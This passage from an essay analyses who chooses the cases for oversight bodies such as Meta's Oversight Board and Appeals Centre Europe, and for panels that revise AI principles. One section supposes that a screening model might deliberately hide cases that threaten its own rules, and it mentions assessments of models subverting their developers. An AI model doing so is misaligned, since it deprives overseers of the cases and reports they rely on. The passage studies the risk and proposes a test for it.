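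Much of this procedure dates from the beginning. Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020) already described a committee that sets criteria, staff who help review appeals, and panels of five. The bigger changes since then are in the kinds of decision the Board issues and the subjects it favors, along with the inclusion of account bans since 2026. Facebook (2020) also promised to respond publicly to recommendations within 30 days, and Meta now has 60.

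### 65 decisions from 558,235 appeals

The Oversight Board (2020) received more than 20,000 cases after user appeals opened in October 2020, and chose six for its first round. Five came from users and one from Facebook. One of the six soon dropped out because it concerned a comment on another user's post, which that user deleted.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* reports 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions. That is one decision for about every 8,600 appeals, whereas the Supreme Court hears one case for every 53 filings. The Board's ratio is approximate because one decision can cover several posts and some appeals date from the year before.

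| Region chosen by the user | Share of cases submitted, 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% |
| Europe | 25% |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% |
| Central and South Asia | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% |

Of users' appeals to restore content, 22.3% concerned bullying and harassment, 17.7% adult nudity and sexual activity, 17.4% violence and incitement, and 16.2% hateful conduct. The annual report doesn't break down the Board's 65 decisions this way, so it can't show whether the mix of cases decided resembles the mix of appeals.

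Of the posts in the board's first six cases, Facebook had removed three as hate speech and the other three under its rules on nudity, dangerous individuals and incitement. None concerned bullying, and only one clearly came from the United States. The committee evidently wasn't trying to choose a representative sample of the cases submitted, although six cases from 2020 are little evidence of what the docket looked like in 2024.

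Meta referred only eight of the cases submitted in 2024. Even if the Board accepted just one of them, a referral was about a thousand times as likely to be accepted as a user's appeal. Meta presumably refers cases it already finds difficult, while users appeal whenever they feel wronged, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect favoritism.

Outsiders sorting the Oversight Board's cases by source can't rely on labels alone. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) has the heading "User Appeal", but according to the text, Meta referred the case and the user never appealed.

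There is little independent evidence on whether the Board's cases are representative. In *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, Chala collected 128 published decisions to find out whether the Board favors the Global North, but information on jurisdiction was too uneven for a reliable analysis. He describes African cases as sparse without giving a figure. If the 2024 decisions had matched the regional distribution of appeals, about two of the 65 would have come from sub-Saharan Africa, so part of any shortage probably arises before the committee selects cases. People who don't know about the Board, or can't easily use its forms, don't submit appeals.

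### Three prices of judgment

At first the Board gave every case it decided a full review. In February 2023 it announced two quicker types of decision, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reported. All three types bind Meta.

| Type | When the Board uses it | What it involves | Decisions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The case deserves an in-depth review | Panel, public comments and recommendations, with a target of 90 days | 32 |
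| Summary | Meta has reversed itself | Analysis of the original decision | 31 |
| Expedited | Delay could have urgent consequences offline | Rapid review without public comments, in 48 hours to 30 days | 2 |

The Board's co-chairs decide whether to take an urgent case, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Oversight Board Will Now Fast-Track Case Reviews*. In 2024 the Board used the expedited procedure for posts about the violence after Venezuela's election. The procedure leaves out public comments, which saves time but removes a chance for outsiders to correct the case file. It therefore suits urgent cases better than cases meant to guide thousands of others.

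### When Meta reverses itself

After the committee shortlists a case, Meta sometimes reconsiders and reverses its own decision. Engadget reported about 80 reversals by February 2023, mostly to restore posts. Such reversals accounted for nearly half of the Board's decisions in 2024.

In these cases, selection alone prompted Meta to correct its mistake before the Board ruled. Meta needed a reason to look again, not an expert's view of the rule. Selection can therefore catch errors even if no panel meets.

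A developer could get the same benefit cheaply. Suppose it has a shortlist of 80 hard cases and pays a staff member $25 per case to compare the model's answer with the text. In 20 cases, the answer plainly breaks a clear rule, which suggests a fault in training. The check costs $2,000 and saves 20 hearings, worth $15,000 at the earlier price of $750 each. A few of the 20 should still go to the panel, because the rule itself may be bad even when it is clear.

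The number of reversals doesn't measure how often Meta errs, because staff and the committee chose those cases. The reversals also correct very few mistakes by themselves. If only one in 100 of the 2024 appeals involved a real mistake, there were about 5,600 mistakes, and 31 reversals would correct about one in 180 of them.

Meta may also have a reason to reverse its decisions early. In the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, only the definition of a standard decision mentions recommendations, so an early reversal could help the company avoid a broader ruling, much as a settlement helps a defendant avoid a trial. A summary decision at least records the mistake. Likewise, a developer that corrects a model before a hearing should keep the original answer on file. Otherwise, the writers may never learn that several such corrections involved the same principle.

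### Criteria that conflict

The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) begin with precedential impact, meaning that a decision should shape Meta's policies and how the company enforces them. Cases should also matter to public discourse and affect a substantial number of people, and the selection should ensure geographic and linguistic diversity. The criteria have no weights, so the committee has to decide how to choose when they conflict.

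The Oversight Board's first round of cases shows how reasons for choosing a case can conflict. Instagram removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post because some of its photographs showed nipples. The same mistake could affect many people, but if the rules already allow such photographs, a verdict mainly corrects enforcement. Another post accused Azerbaijanis of destroying churches in Baku. Fewer people write about that dispute, but the case raises a harder question about when political anger becomes hate speech. A third post quoted a former prime minister of Malaysia on killing French people. His position made the post important to public debate, but it could also make the verdict a poor guide to posts that quote little-known people.

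Unlike the other criteria, diversity depends on the rest of the docket. A first case in Burmese adds more variety than a sixth in English. The committee therefore has to reconsider the remaining cases after each choice, rather than give each case a fixed score and take the highest.

Since October 2022, the Board has also used its strategic priorities as criteria for selecting cases. The original seven were elections, crises, gender, hate speech, governments' use of Meta's platforms, fair treatment of users, and automation. The revised list in the Board's *Strategic Priorities* adds the rights and interests of young people. It drops fair treatment of users as a separate priority, although the Board still describes that as an aim of all its work.

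The Board expects Meta to consider its priorities when referring cases, and encourages users to do the same when they appeal. This probably brings in more relevant cases, but it also gives people a reason to present an ordinary complaint as one about a priority such as elections, just as lawyers claim conflicts between courts that turn out not to exist. The staff who read the longlist therefore have to judge the post itself, however the appeal describes it.

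### Scope and the account cases

Until 2026, users could appeal to the Board only about specific posts, not the loss of a whole account, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) explained. The Board responded with a pilot, which began when Meta referred the case of an Instagram account with 70,000 followers. Meta had banned the account after it posted threats about a journalist.

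The Board upheld the ban but raised concerns about due process, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Among other things, it suggested that Meta let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and notify them when AI has penalized their account. It made no formal recommendations because this was a test case. More than 750 people sent comments, many about bans imposed without explanation or apparently without human involvement.

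In December 2026 the Oversight Board announced another account case, which Meta had also referred. Meta had disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer had examined the picture before the ban.

Both cases raise questions about how much one profile picture or a few posts should count. But neither is much like the complaints in the comments, which were about automated systems and missing explanations. If the Board hears only cases that Meta refers, it could end up refining the rules for deliberate bans without examining the mistaken ones. Choosing some account cases at random from users' complaints would test the system better.

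The Board can also respond to events without opening a case. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement about elections that responded to Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, among other events (Oversight Board, 2026). Such a statement can quickly draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't bind Meta as a case decision does.

### Information and speed

The Board also depends on Meta for much of what it knows about a case. Under the 2022 rulebook, Meta supplies the case history and its reasons for the decision, and it can decline a panel's request for more information. In announcing the Romanian case, the Board cited Meta for the fact that the account had posted only its profile picture. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza said in May 2026 that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer questions about them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms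 funding for Oversight Board*. This is reassuring, though a right to see the records would give the Board more than a promise to answer questions does.

Another common complaint is that the Board is slow. Meta disabled the Romanian account in February 2026, and the Board announced the case about ten months later, before the panel had decided anything. Meta may have caused some of that delay, since the Board had to wait for Meta to refer the case. The Board's main response is the expedited procedure, which it rarely uses.

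Newton concludes in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that few people are satisfied with the Board's first five years. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, the Board also acknowledged frustrations but argued that it had made Meta more transparent and accountable. The Board's annual report counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says 74% are in place, in progress or, by Meta's account, already company practice. Published information confirms full implementation of only 60, or about one in five. This still suggests that a small docket can change a company's rules, though by less than the 74% figure implies.

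### Appeals Centre Europe

Unlike the Oversight Board, Appeals Centre Europe takes every dispute that falls within its scope and contains enough information, whether or not the case is important. The centre is an independent body, certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act, that settles disputes between users and social media platforms. Anyone in the EU can submit a dispute free of charge.

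Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| | Oversight Board, 2024 | Appeals Centre Europe, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 558,235 | over 24,000 |
| Cases it must decide | none | about 12,400 eligible disputes |
| Decisions | 65 | over 10,200 |
| Time | 90-day target for standard decisions | 65 days on average |
| Legal force | binding | non-binding |
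| General policy recommendations | 48 | none |

The centre has reviewed far less content than its number of decisions suggests. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. It examined the content in about 2,900 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A body that doesn't choose its cases can therefore still end up reviewing a selected set, because platforms control which content it sees.

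How often the centre overturns platforms also depends on who complains. Three organizations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the centre saw the content, and it overturned the platform in 68% of them. Without those disputes, the overall overturn rate would be roughly 54%. Platforms are known to have followed the centre's decisions in only a handful of the three organizations' cases.

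### Which approach suits AI principles

Influential rulings are the better aim for refining principles. The people writing the principles can use only a limited number of verdicts, and one good change to the text can affect thousands of later answers. A case about a video of a sexual assault in India led the Board to recommend an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. The Board reports that more than 15,000 pieces of content met the new criteria in three months from December 2024, including some that Meta would previously have removed. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions contain no such recommendations.

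Individual disputes are still a useful source of cases. The centre overturned 80% of the decisions to leave up suspected scams that it reviewed, but only 31% of those on suspected misinformation. These rates cover only the disputes people submitted, and the first is based on 45 cases, but they suggest where to look for faults in the rules or their enforcement. A developer could also let users dispute an answer and have crowd raters compare it with the text. It could correct clear mistakes at once and send experts a few cases from any subject where raters often reject the answer or disagree about what the text requires.

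But a system that relies on complaints would probably miss the father's request. If the assistant explains his daughter's messages, he has no reason to complain, and she doesn't know that he asked. The developer would have to add that case to the docket itself.

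## Who controls the choice of cases

If the father's request reaches a panel only when the developer adds it, the developer decides whether any expert gets to question the rule that applies to the father. Political scientists call this agenda-setting power, the ability to influence outcomes by choosing which questions get decided. A developer with this power can shape the principles even when the panel is expert, honest and free to rule as it likes.

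### Questions that never come up

In the classic account, *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argue that a group's power includes its ability to keep a threatening issue from being raised and to confine public debate to matters that do it little harm. They were replying to political scientists who measured power by who won open disputes. They describe a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects no support, so the minutes would show no disagreement.

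Critics objected that nobody can study decisions that didn't happen, and that an issue may be missing simply because few people care about it. A developer can partly avoid this problem by keeping a list of the cases it discarded, but the list won't include cases that nobody wrote.

Something similar happened at Meta in January 2025, when the company announced that it would end its fact-checking program and loosen its moderation rules. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta didn't consult the Oversight Board beforehand, and that the Board's co-chair called the changes a surprise. The Board could issue binding rulings on individual posts, but it had no say in one of the largest changes to the rules governing them. It later examined Meta's plan to expand Community Notes, the user-written notes that had already replaced professional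 fact-checking in the United States.

### Choosing the winner by ordering the votes

Control over the order of votes can matter as much as control over the questions. Suppose a panel of three has to choose one of three drafts for requests like the father's:

- Draft A: the assistant reports signs of danger and explains nothing else.
- Draft B: the assistant leaves the messages alone and helps the parent prepare for a conversation.
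- Draft C: the assistant explains all the messages, but only after the parent has told the child.

| Panel member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | A | B | C |
| Family lawyer | B | C | A |
| Youth worker | C | A | B |

The psychologist and the youth worker prefer draft A to draft B. The psychologist and the lawyer prefer B to C. The lawyer and the youth worker prefer C to A. Each draft therefore loses to one of the others, and the result depends on which two the panel compares first.

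| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The draft left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants A to win only has to propose voting on B against C first.

The members could respond to the chair's choice of order by voting strategically. If the first vote is between A and B, the psychologist may realize that A would go on to lose to C, her last choice, and vote for B instead. B then wins both votes. But if all three members vote this way, each of the three orders still produces a different winner, and a chair who expects this can pick another order.

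Such cycles are probably uncommon on small panels. If three members each rank three drafts at random, a cycle arises one time in 18. A cycle can't arise if the drafts run from strict to permissive and each member prefers drafts closer to their own position, because the middle member's favorite then beats every other draft. A panel can also easily check for a cycle by voting on all three pairs, which would show whether any draft has a stable majority.

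The risk is greater when drafts differ in more than one respect, such as how much the assistant reveals and how old the child is. In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models*, McKelvey (1976) studied voters who prefer proposals closer to their own ideal. He proved that if no proposal can beat all the others, someone who controls the sequence of votes can lead the group from any proposal to any other, even one that every member likes less than the first. The proof assumes this person knows everyone's preferences, can call as many votes as needed, and faces voters who don't plan ahead. Few chairs have that much control, so the theorem shows only what is possible.

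Plott and Levine tested agenda control with real voters in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They had already used it in a flying club that was choosing new aircraft, where they helped design the agenda and got the fleet they wanted. In the laboratory, committees chose among five options by majority vote. Each member earned money depending on which option won, and knew only their own payoffs. The agenda split the options into two groups, the committee voted to keep one, and the process repeated until one option remained. Different agendas led to different winners, generally the ones Plott and Levine had designed them to produce.

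The experiment is good evidence that an agenda can change a result without changing anyone's preferences. The effect may be weaker on an expert panel, whose members hear each other's reasons and can ask for a different order. But members can't do much about a case they never see, so control of the docket is harder to resist than control of the voting agenda.

### Five powers over the docket

At least five choices determine whether a panel hears the father's request and in what form. In most developers' projects, company staff probably make all of them and may regard them as technical work.

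| Power | Who usually holds it | What it could do to the father's request |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the generation prompt | Researchers who build the pool | A prompt about threats to users' privacy would probably not produce it, since the daughter isn't the user |
| Choosing the screening models | Engineers | Three models that all decline would make it look settled |
| Setting the thresholds | Engineers or the project's manager | It passes at a disagreement score of 1.5 but might fail at 2.5 |
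| Framing the case | Whoever writes the summary | "A worried father" and "a man who secretly copied a girl's messages" are both accurate |
| Deciding when the panel hears it | The project's manager | After a product launch, users may already rely on the current answer |

The generation prompt deserves the most attention because no later step can add a subject that the prompt left out. Thresholds are easier to check, since anyone with the scores can work out which cases would pass at a different cutoff.

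### OpenAI's choice of questions

OpenAI's collective alignment study, which compared public judgments with the Model Spec, is a well-documented example. OpenAI acknowledges that the requests it had selected beforehand "shaped the feedback". Hitzig and colleagues report that the team developed these requests by building realistic scenarios around twelve principles in the February 2025 Model Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective, including "Uphold fairness", "Be empathetic" and "Don't respond with erotica or gore". None of the twelve titles mentions privacy, although "Stay in bounds" is broad enough to include it.

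Choosing cases by starting from existing principles is a sensible way to learn whether people agree with those principles, but it works poorly for finding subjects the text has overlooked.

The answers were also limited in advance. A model generated different views of the ideal answer, a model then wrote answers to match, and participants could rank only those answers. They could propose criteria, but other participants never saw these and so couldn't support them.

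In the full version of the dataset, each criterion's weight in the scores is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If their average ratings are equal, a criterion that OpenAI prepared and 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that a single participant wrote. This weighting has a good statistical reason, since 16 ratings are more reliable than one, but it still favors ideas that the researchers supplied.

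OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially those at the platform level, so the public had the least influence over the rules that bind users most firmly.

None of this suggests that OpenAI chose the requests to get a flattering result. It deliberately picked subjects on which people might disagree, which probably lowered the rate of agreement. It also published the data, so outsiders can look for gaps. But the reported agreement of about 80% applies only to questions that OpenAI selected, and participants could not add the father's request to the list.

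### Models that select cases about their own rules

A developer may use a model to write, screen or summarize the cases used to revise that model's own principles. This creates a conflict of interest like that of an official who sorts complaints about his own office. The result can be biased even if the model has no motive, because training can lead it to rate its usual answer as correct and a challenge to that answer as unimportant.

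Researchers have demonstrated parts of this problem. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. In the stress test, the models that generated requests refused to write many dangerous ones. OpenAI warns that its automated proposals for rewording the Spec can change depending on which model ranks the answers.

Models can also lose important facts through unreliability rather than self-interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an outside investigation of OpenAI after the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face. The investigators had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

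A model might deliberately hide cases to protect rules it prefers, but this is still conjecture. The model would have to recognize that the cases could change its training, prefer one outcome, and act on that preference without anyone noticing. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for safety risks, is examining a broader version of this question at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessment covers whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether anyone could detect such reasoning.

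A developer can test a screening model for bias without establishing a motive. Suppose the developer hides 100 old cases in the pool, 50 whose verdicts tightened the rules for the model they govern and 50 whose verdicts loosened them. If the screening model flags 40 of the cases that loosened the rules but only 20 of those that tightened them, the gap is too large to be chance. It could reflect self-protection, or the cases that tightened the rules may have been less obvious. Either way, the developer should replace the screening model or send more of the cases it rejected to people. The simplest precaution is to exclude the model whose rules are under review from screening, although a closely related model may miss the same cases.

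### The case for each side

Developers have good reasons to choose the cases themselves. They can see what people ask, while an outside group would have to guess or rely on complaints. Real conversations are also private, and realistic cases about biological weapons may be too dangerous to circulate. Developers can act faster when an assistant is already giving a harmful answer. A developer also bears legal responsibility for its product, so it has reason to resist a list of cases drawn up by people who won't answer for the consequences.

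An article excerpted by The Living Library recommends that AI developers set up internal courts to interpret ambiguous rules and build up a body of rulings, an approach it describes as much better suited to AI than Meta's Oversight Board. This would make the process more formal but keep most control over the choice of cases inside the company. Such a court could make verdicts more consistent, but if company managers decide which disputes it hears, they would still set its agenda.

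Legal liability can also give a developer a reason to avoid a case. A record that experts found a dangerous fault in March could hurt the company in a lawsuit over an injury in June. Outsiders don't have that worry, and they may notice people whom the company overlooks, such as the daughter or speakers of a language that few staff understand. The public will also trust a panel's approval less if the company picked every question.

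Outside control means little if the company decides what outsiders can examine. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can access only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz calls the four good choices but agrees that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

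The Apollo agreement does include one useful protection. Apollo can report which questions it could not assess, when OpenAI has declined to confirm information from employees, and how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. A panel on AI principles should have a similar right to list the cases it asked for and didn't get.

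Outsiders aren't automatically independent either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluation groups share funders and staff with each other and with the AI industry. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. One such link is weak evidence that the two groups would overlook the same problems, but a developer shouldn't assume that separate organizations have independent points of view.

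The choice of outsiders also affects which subjects the cases cover. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI oversight. One, from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, focused on the race to develop new capabilities. Another, from 84 signatories based mainly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of the "global majority", stressed human rights and inequality. The four letters had relatively few signatories in common. These groups would probably nominate quite different cases, so if one of them held all the outside places, the agenda would still be narrow.

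The Oversight Board's test of political speech, covered earlier, shows the value and limits of letting outsiders choose the questions. The Board chose a subject that no AI company had asked it to examine, and Meta, which funds the Board and had a model in the test, had no role in the research. But the Board is devoted to free expression, so it asked about refusals to criticize governments, whereas a child-protection charity would have asked about something else.

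### What Oversight Board members propose

Several members of the Oversight Board have urged AI companies to create similar bodies. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for bodies that issue binding decisions, publish their reasons and control their own membership, with fixed terms, members from around the world, and funding that a company can't withdraw.

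They don't say who should select the cases. Two of their requirements affect the choice indirectly, because a defined remit would limit what the body can hear and a duty to act would make it harder for the body to ignore an awkward problem. But a body could meet both and still depend on the company to send it cases, as the Board has so far done for disabled accounts.

*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board, comes closer to the issue. It recommends that an oversight body have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks, not just respond to individual cases after harm has occurred. Such a body could put a subject on its own agenda before any user complained. The article also suggests including engineers, health specialists and people with direct experience of harm, but like Yoshino and Lemos, it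 gives no procedure for choosing among cases.

Nossel makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. A bill of rights would help in selecting cases if it gave people a specific claim to bring. A user could argue that an answer violated a stated right, which is easier to assess than a complaint that the assistant lacked wisdom. The daughter would benefit only if those rights also covered people who aren't using the model.

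On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. It had already been looking for a role beyond Meta. In July, Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, and that the Board had no formal way to influence the companies whose models it had tested. In its statement on Meta's renewed funding, the Board also said that other companies "have not yet embraced" this level of independent scrutiny.

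AI companies have been more willing to admit technical evaluators. The agreements OpenAI signed in November cover the safety of its models and safeguards during training and internal use. They don't let anyone choose the hard cases used to revise the Model Spec, so they don't meet the demand that Board members have made.

### Dividing the power to choose

A developer doesn't have to hand over the whole docket to limit its own control. Each of the following remedies restricts a different power.

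| Remedy | Power it limits | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public petitions | Leaving a subject out of the pool | Staff have to read them, and organized groups can dominate |
| Places for outside groups | Leaving a subject out, and framing it if the group writes the case | Somebody has to choose the groups |
| Random draws | Choosing the screening models and thresholds | They can't find a case that is missing from the pool |
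| Minority right to add cases | A majority's control over selection | Each added case takes another's place |
| Published rejections with reasons | Dropping a case quietly | Staff time, and some details must stay private |
| Rotating selectors | One group's lasting influence | New selectors lack experience and may rely on permanent staff |

Petitions favor people who can organize, even though they look like the most democratic method. Suppose 10,000 users can each support 20 of 1,000 proposed cases, and the 20 cases with the most support get a hearing. If 9,500 users spread their votes evenly, each case gets 190 votes from them. If the other 500 users, 5% of the total, all support the same 20 cases, those cases get 690 votes each and take all 20 hearings.

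Research on Community Notes on X suggests that small groups can also keep things off an agenda. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, a minority of 5% to 20% of raters, acting strategically, can suppress notes that others find helpful. AI tools make it easier to run many accounts, so petition counts are becoming less reliable. A developer should use petitions to discover new kinds of case and ignore the number of signatures. But the daughter won't petition about a request she doesn't know exists, so a youth organization would need a place of its own.

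A minority right, like the Supreme Court's rule of four, helps only if the minority has enough votes to use it. If one of six selectors represents teenagers and adding a case takes two votes, that selector still needs an ally. Letting each selector add one case a year without anyone else's agreement would solve this and add at most six hearings a year.

Rotation works best when it includes the people who write the generation prompts. If only the final selectors change, each new group will choose from a pool with the same gaps. Even with rotation, a manager can postpone an awkward case after the selectors have accepted it. A published deadline for hearing accepted cases would prevent that, with an exception for cases that need more facts.

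These protections are affordable together. In the $60,000 plan, crowd raters marked 178 flagged cases for expert attention, and the panel heard 40 of them. Writing a short reason for each of the other 138, at $25 apiece, would cost $3,450 and reduce the total number of hearings from 53 to 48. If outside groups wrote four of those 48 cases and another 12 were drawn at random, the developer would still choose two-thirds of the cases.
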